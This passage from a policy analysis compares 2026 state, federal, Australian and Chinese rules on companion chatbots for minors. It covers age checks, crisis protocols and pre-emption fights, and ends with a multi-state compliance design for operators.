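Connecticut's restriction depends on what a companion chatbot could do. Tobey and colleagues explain that an operator may not offer one to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. The list of these interactions is longer than in other states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

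In most other states, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent harmful replies. To illustrate the difference, suppose a companion writes a harmful reply once in 10,000 turns and the output filter catches 90% of them. One harmful reply then reaches a user every 100,000 turns, or ten a day if minors exchange a million turns a day with the service. The operator could argue that a 90% filter is a reasonable measure, but it would struggle to argue that the chatbot isn't capable of harmful replies when ten a day are predictable.

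Read literally, this standard could bar minors from almost any language model, since none is perfectly reliable. Newsom vetoed a California bill with a similar standard in 2025 because he feared it could lead to a total ban. A court might interpret "capable" to mean capable in normal use with the safeguards running, which would make the operator's own test results central evidence. That interpretation would also give a cautious operator a reason to test less, because a red-teaming report that documents a harmful reply makes the harm foreseeable.

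Colorado's law focuses on the operator's efforts, requiring "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate age. Georgia's law also requires such methods, but only in proportion to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. An estimate based on account activity might satisfy this standard without asking every adult for a selfie. On 11 August 2026, Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules, which Tobey and colleagues expect may shape enforcement.

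### Australia and China

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes, which industry groups drafted and eSafety registered, require operators to keep pornography and other restricted material, such as content that promotes self-harm, away from children. These requirements apply to the age check and to whatever controls the chatbot's replies. Unlike New York's rules, the codes regulate content rather than the relationship, so a companion that tells a 15-year-old it loves them, without sexual or other restricted content, would break New York's rules but probably not the codes. None of the four companies eSafety questioned had robust age assurance in late 2025, so complying required a substantial change.

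China's rules on human-like AI interaction services regulate more of what happens during a conversation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. It required operators to recognise signs of extreme emotion or dependence and intervene. If a user stated an intention to die by suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before minors used emotional companionship services, and separate consent before operators trained models on users' conversations. The draft shows which layers China set out to regulate, but operators' exact duties today may differ because regulators can change a draft before adopting it.

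A human takeover goes well beyond any escalation step in the US laws above. A person could use judgement in the cases where a hotline number is least likely to be enough, but the operator would need trained staff on duty all night. The operator would also have much more reason to collect contact details and monitor conversations closely, which some users will find frightening.

### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

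Congress has several bills that would regulate companion chatbots, but none appears to have become law by December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest major step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban companions for under-18s and require age verification | Passed a Senate committee 22–0 on 30 April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Create family accounts that parents manage | Passed a Senate committee |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Require operators to tell minors that the chatbot isn't human, among other duties | Passed a Senate committee |
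| SAFE KIDS Act | Set child-safety, privacy and parental-control rules | Introduced on 23 June 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Require notices every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Passed the House |

The GUARD Act is the strictest. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that senators narrowed its age checks to companion chatbots and dropped a reminder every 30 minutes, but raised the criminal fine to $250,000 per offence. Operators could verify ages with identity documents or information that a bank, operating system or app store already holds. The SAFE KIDS Act has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The House and Senate disagree about how strict to be. Several senators have called the House's wider package of online safety bills "toothless",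 according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

A federal law could also override state laws, which is called pre-emption. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). That December, President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws through a litigation task force. But Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, notes that the order lists child safety among the subjects that federal law should not pre-empt, and thinks this may have encouraged states to legislate on it.

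That exception helps Article 48 more than Article 47, because Article 48's limits on what chatbots may say to minors are plainly about child safety and Article 47's crisis protocol for adults is not. An administration could therefore keep its promise on children and still challenge the protocol.

Congress has considered several ways to divide federal and state powers:

- A House draft from June 2026 would stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years but let them regulate its use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Crisis notices would almost certainly survive. An operator might argue that Article 48's rule on optimising for engagement regulates how companies train models.
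- Senator Marsha Blackburn's office described a narrower approach, in which federal law would displace only state laws on the same subjects. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* says the talks paired this with children's online safety bills. If the final package included a weak chatbot law, it could replace stronger state ones.
- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.

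The state laws stand until Congress passes one of these bills. States can also use older laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, says that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### Objections and the supporters' answers

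Even some supporters of age checks worry about privacy. U.S. Senator Alex Padilla of California (not the state senator behind Adam's Law) voted for the GUARD Act but was concerned about the security of the data. The Software and Information Industry Association asked the committee to reject the bill, partly because of the large-scale collection of identity documents. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that legislators are copying age verification from social media laws, where it doesn't work well.

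New York's law addresses the objection fairly well by requiring immediate deletion of age-check data and an alternative to government identification, but it doesn't remove the objection entirely. Adults who want a companion with a personality must still prove their age, and the deletion rule doesn't help users who stay away because they don't trust it.

The objection about vague wording is stronger. Atkins (2026), in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*, reports that business groups call New York's law unconstitutionally vague. Gluck, who supports neither side in her comments to the Associated Press, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." For example, if a student asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, a chatbot that answers "I prefer the second" seems to express a personal opinion, but it could give the same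 advice without seeming to do so by answering "The second states your argument sooner." A history app in which Abraham Lincoln answers questions may break the rule against human characters.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, says the law "sets clear legal parameters", according to WPDH's *NY First in the Nation with AI Law for Kids*. That description fits the rules on secrecy, sexual content and self-harm, but not the rule on flattery, a term the law doesn't define. James can fix much of this through regulations, which the law lets her office write.

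Vagueness also makes the speech problem worse, because a company that can't tell what the law prohibits will block more than it has to. The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation raised both concerns about the revised GUARD Act. California's committee staff argued that an AI system acting on its own has no free-speech rights. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because users have an interest in what they can read and in the characters they write.

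Companies also object to the number of different laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in its November edition, up from 98 in 34 states in August. Ambrose warns that this patchwork would complicate compliance without meaningfully protecting children. But most bills never become law. KESQ describes crisis detection and response as the closest thing to a national baseline, and an operator that already has a detector can adapt it to another state fairly cheaply. Connecticut's capability test illustrates the problem much better because it has a different goal from the other states' laws.

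The last major dispute is over which products the laws should exempt. The Business Council of New York State called the definition in Article 48 overly broad and said the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Tech:NYC, an industry group, also complained about cutting children off from tools that help them learn, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). The law doesn't ban homework help, but a general assistant would need a restricted version for students.

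eSafety's survey found that most children who confide in chatbots had not used a companion app, so a narrower definition that exempted general assistants would miss most of these children. This is the best argument for New York's broad definition. It would be fairer to apply the crisis rules to every product, and the rules on opinions and human characters only to products that simulate a relationship.

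The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the law, says large technology companies "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in other states. Gluck and Fryc's August tracker lists one veto and eight inactive bills. But two of the inactive bills were in Hawaii and Washington, which passed other chatbot bills, so the list can't show how many failed because of lobbying.

### Building one product for several states

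An operator could build a separate version for each state, but it would have to know where each user was and update every version when a law changed. Applying the strictest rule at each layer in every state is simpler. The table shows what that would involve from July 2027, when California's main rules for children begin.

| Layer | What the operator would build | States that set the standard |
|---|---|---|
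| Age assurance | A restricted version for everyone until a check shows that they are an adult; California's device signal where available; at least two other methods; immediate deletion | New York and California |
| Character and replies for minors | No human persona, claimed relationship, personal opinions, flattery or romance | New York and California |
| Character for adults | No express claim to be human | Washington |
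| Memory for minors | No personal information from earlier sessions or from more than 12 hours ago | New York |
| Crisis detector and referral | Detection of suicide risk, self-harm, eating disorders, severe emotional crises and violence, for all ages, with evidence for the suicide-risk method | Washington, California, Hawaii and others |
| Escalation | A next step that clinicians have designed for users who remain at risk | Oregon |
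| Notices | At the start and every three hours for everyone; hourly for minors | New York, Connecticut, Georgia and Washington |
| Session limits for minors | One hour at a time and two hours a day by default | California |
| Testing | Repeated attempts to produce each listed harm in the minors' version | Connecticut and California |
| Records | A log of referrals for annual filings | California and Oregon |

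The operator still has to reconcile New York's limits on emotional questions with the further intervention that Oregon requires. One solution is for the app, rather than the character, to display "Are you thinking about suicide?" above buttons for a hotline when the detector flags a message. This looks much less like a companion probing a child's feelings, and it works even if the model misses the risk. For risk that builds up over several chats, the operator needs legal advice or new regulations in New York, because even a stored risk score may count as information about a minor's mental health.

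The minors' version would have no human character, no personal memory after a session ends and no claim of friendship. It might be a good homework assistant, but few people would call it a companion, so a small operator may decide to exclude minors. The operator would still need the age check, the crisis protocol and the notices, but it would not have to build a separate product that passes Connecticut's test. Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for minors, and the GUARD Act would force every other companion company to do the same.
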